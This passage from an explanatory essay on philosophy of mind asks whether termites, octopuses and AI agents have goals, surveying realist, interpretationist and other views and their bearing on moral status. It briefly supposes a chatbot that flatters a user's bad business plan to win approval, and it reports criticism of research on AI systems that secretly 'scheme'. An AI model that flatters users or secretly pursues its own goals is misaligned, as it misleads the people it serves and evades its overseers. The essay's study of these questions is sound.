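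They are right about how researchers work. Bush and colleagues found the arrows in the Sokoban network by looking for activity that predicted where the network would push boxes. But the fact that researchers need an idea to find something doesn't make the idea part of what they found. Error is a harder problem for Egan. The ants on stilts overshot their nest, although their neurons had presumably added correctly. To say what went wrong, we have to compare the total with where the nest was, and missing the nest is bad for an ant whether or not anyone explains it.

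### Goals that get in each other's way

A cleaning robot could have two goals, a tidy floor and a charged battery, and could represent both and be able to achieve either in many ways. But if it turned back to pick something up whenever it headed for the charger, its battery would eventually run out with the floor still untidy. The robot would be a poor agent even though each goal passes Ward's test.

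Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists usually overlook this kind of failure. Dennett can't, because taking the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do from what would be rational given *all* its goals, and nobody could predict the robot very well that way. Accounts based on the stance therefore require coherence. Realists identify each representation separately, so their accounts allow a system to have dozens of goals that constantly defeat one another.

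Shea wants realists to add coherence as a requirement. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary from April 2026, he gives the example of wanting both food and social status. He doesn't gorge himself at a buffet, because his friends would think less of him. To act coherently, he has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, rather than favour one and then immediately undo the result for the sake of the other. People often fail at this, so Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree. He also thinks a system needs more mechanisms for coherence as its ways of choosing become more complex, because its goals can conflict in more ways.

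Requiring a mechanism that keeps a system from undermining its own goals improves realism, and one can test for such a mechanism. The suppression among a fruit fly's FC2 cells may be a simple example. Coherence alone isn't enough, however. The Watt governor never undermines its own goal, because it does only one thing.

### What does a chatbot want?

Dennett's view is a form of *interpretationism*, which the philosopher Donald Davidson also defended. On this view, an AI system can quite easily have goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that combine a language model with a stored memory. Park and colleagues created one such agent in 2023, and its initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents also consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. An interpretationist can therefore say that this agent wants to hold a party,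 if that explains what it does across many situations.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a similar argument about words. A library passes on what people have written without meaning anything by it. But a language model sometimes uses a new name for a new thing, so it can't be passing on somebody else's use of the name. It is easier to explain this by saying that the model intends to refer to the thing than by describing its calculations. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that the model has intentions.

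Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reason in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a chatbot's words can have literal meaning only if the chatbot has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have, so its words are meaningless. Both arguments connect meaning with intention. To choose between them, we need an independent way to tell whether a chatbot has intentions, and interpretationists and their critics disagree about what that would be.

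Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both the model's internals and its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation, including teleosemantics. But a model could represent a great deal about the world without wanting anything.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests asking whether a chatbot replies for a reason, as people do when they answer a question because they want to help. Several goals would each explain most of a chatbot's replies. It might want to continue the text plausibly, to help the user, or to win the user's approval. All three would lead it to say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. But if a user proudly shows it a bad business plan, a chatbot that wants to help should point out the flaws, while one that wants approval may praise the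 plan. With tests like this, we can rule out some descriptions without looking inside the model. We may also find that no single description fits, if the chatbot is frank with one user and flatters the next.

### Can anyone find the goal inside?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor inner activity can tell us objectively what a system's goal is. They begin with a proposal to measure goal-directedness by how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal as well as possible. Suppose a mouse is in a maze with a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Every move is then a perfect way to reach the hole, so a mouse that wanders at random looks just like one that wants to be swallowed. Requiring that the mouse's choices affect the outcome might exclude this case, but it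 doesn't help us decide whether an ordinary mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

Goals can also be hard to identify by looking inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. And a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it specifies cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They trained a probe to identify which task a network had learned from its connection strengths. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't directly encode goals.

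The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and the probe had to find something that hundreds of separately trained networks had in common. Bush and colleagues studied the activity of one network as it played, and changed its route by changing that activity. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse example is a better argument, but it shows only that the mouse's internal goal may differ from the one an observer would name. An experimenter could offer the mouse yellow wax and white cheese and see which it chooses.

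Research on apes shows how easily people choose the wrong description. In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for swans, or she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. When Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teachers had just signed. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning secretly pursue goals of their own, risks repeating these mistakes. They criticised it for relying on striking anecdotes and using mental vocabulary without a clear theory. Like Morgan's canon, their warning is a reason to test other explanations without assuming that they are true.

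### Is an AI system more like an octopus or its arm?

Even if a goal explains some behaviour well, we may attribute that goal to the wrong thing. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca starts from an influential account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without outside control, and learns from experience. A self-driving car that finds its own way round an obstacle seems to meet these conditions, and so does an octopus's arm. Figà-Talamanca thinks the example of the arm is a good reason to reject the account.

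Suppose a severed octopus arm grasps some food and bends. It could be fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. In a whole octopus, we call the same movement fetching because it brings the food to the mouth. Figà-Talamanca concludes that an agent needs "functional unity", meaning that the same system must both generate and pursue its goals. The arm doesn't generate goals, and he argues that AI systems don't either, since a self-driving car goes somewhere only because a passenger wants to go there.

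One could object that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can see what a sailor is trying to do by watching that sailor alone, whereas a compass has a purpose only for the person using it. But by this standard, the Sokoban network is more like the sailor, because we can see that it is trying to get a box onto a target without knowing anything about its users. Its goal came from its training, but a system can have a goal that came from outside it, just as an employee can pursue a task assigned by a manager.

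### What depends on the answer

These views have different implications for a termite, an octopus and an AI agent:

| View | Termite | Octopus | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Nobody has found a represented goal | Probably represents some goals, though the evidence is indirect | Some systems represent small goals, such as where to push a box |
| Dennett | Has a goal only as far as this helps to predict what it does | Has beliefs and goals | Has whatever beliefs and goals best predict what it does |
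| Egan | Has real mechanisms, but what they are about is a gloss | The same | The same |
| Figà-Talamanca | Probably an agent | An agent, though its arms are not | Not an agent by itself |

The differences matter most for *moral status*, which something has if we ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. Long and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an AI system might have moral status if it had "robust agency", which means pursuing goals through represented beliefs and desires. Shea takes this to require real inner representations that the system calculates with in various ways. If realists are right, researchers can look for robust agency by experiment. On present evidence, a termite lacks it and an octopus is a good candidate. An AI agent would need more than a few small, short-lived goals, and if Shea is also right, its goals would have to fit together.

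Beliefs and desires in Dennett's sense are too common to give something moral status. Dennett said that treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs and desires implies nothing about whether it is conscious or belongs to the moral community. If such desires were enough, it would be wrong to switch off a chess program that was about to win, and perhaps to delete Block's table. Someone who accepts Dennett's view of goals should therefore base moral status on something else, such as the capacity to suffer.

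Egan holds that the content of a desire, including a human one, depends on what a scientist is trying to explain. If she is right, that content can't determine whether we may switch off an AI system. It can't determine whether people matter either, and nobody would conclude that they don't. Her view is therefore a reason to doubt that moral status depends on representation at all.

AI companies have started to look for evidence of what their systems want. In May 2025, Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, which Eleos AI helped to carry out. According to a passage quoted by Daily Nous (2025), Claude had "consistent behavioral preferences", avoiding tasks that could contribute to harm and preferring creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence of what Claude wants. A realist would also want to know what produces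 the choices, because a model trained to refuse harmful tasks might do so consistently without any inner state that represented avoiding harm.
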